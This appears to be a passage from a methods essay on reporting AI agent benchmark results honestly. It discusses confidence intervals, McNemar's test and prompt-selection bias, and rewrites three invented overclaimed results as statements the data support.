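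They do use the subset to support the claim that all 16 systems commit to an answer too readily. The systems gave a definite verdict on 26% to 60% of the cases that couldn't be settled from the record, but wrongly declined to give one on only 5% to 17% of the others. This difference is large enough to see in 148 cases, and it also appears in the full set of 750.

However, they also conclude that for a given model the scaffold is "a cost choice, not a capability choice". They tested one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in three scaffolds on the same 148 cases. Its accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 66.9%, and no difference was significant. For one pair of scaffolds, the reported gap of 3.4 points and p-value of 0.46 imply a 95% interval from about 10 points worse to 4 points better. The data support the narrower claim that the test found no clear difference in accuracy, while the amount of text the model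 generated differed by a factor of 4.3.

### Three claims rewritten

The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Overclaim | Supported statement |
| --- | --- |
| "Agent A outperforms agent B by 10 points." | "We drew 40 of the benchmark's 400 tasks at random and ran each agent once per task in the same scaffold. A solved 26 and B solved 22. The gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 28, so we can't tell which agent is better." |
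| "Model M is better than model N at web research." | "In one scaffold, the best of eight prompts brought model M to 72% on 50 tasks. Model N scored 64% with the only prompt we tried. M's score is probably too high, because we chose its prompt using the same tasks." |
| "Our agent never leaks customer data." | "The agent leaked no data in 60 test requests. We wrote five variants of each of 12 situations, which we drew at random from last month's records. The upper 95% limit on the leak rate is 6% if the requests are independent, and 26% if all variants of a situation give the same result." |

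In the first example, A solved nine tasks that B failed, and B solved five that A failed, which gives p = 0.42 on McNemar's test. The original claim reports the observed gap correctly but presents it as an established difference.

The second example does not mention that M's score came from the best of eight prompts. If the eight prompts were equally good and any two gave different results on 30% of the tasks, luck alone would raise the best score by about 8 points on average, which is M's whole lead. A fairer test would try the same number of prompts with each model and score each model's best prompt on new tasks. Even then, the claim would apply only to the scaffold tested.

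No number of clean runs can prove the third claim, but the evaluator could have supported a stronger statement with the same number of runs by writing one request for each of 60 situations. The 6% limit would then have held without assuming that variants of the same situation are independent.
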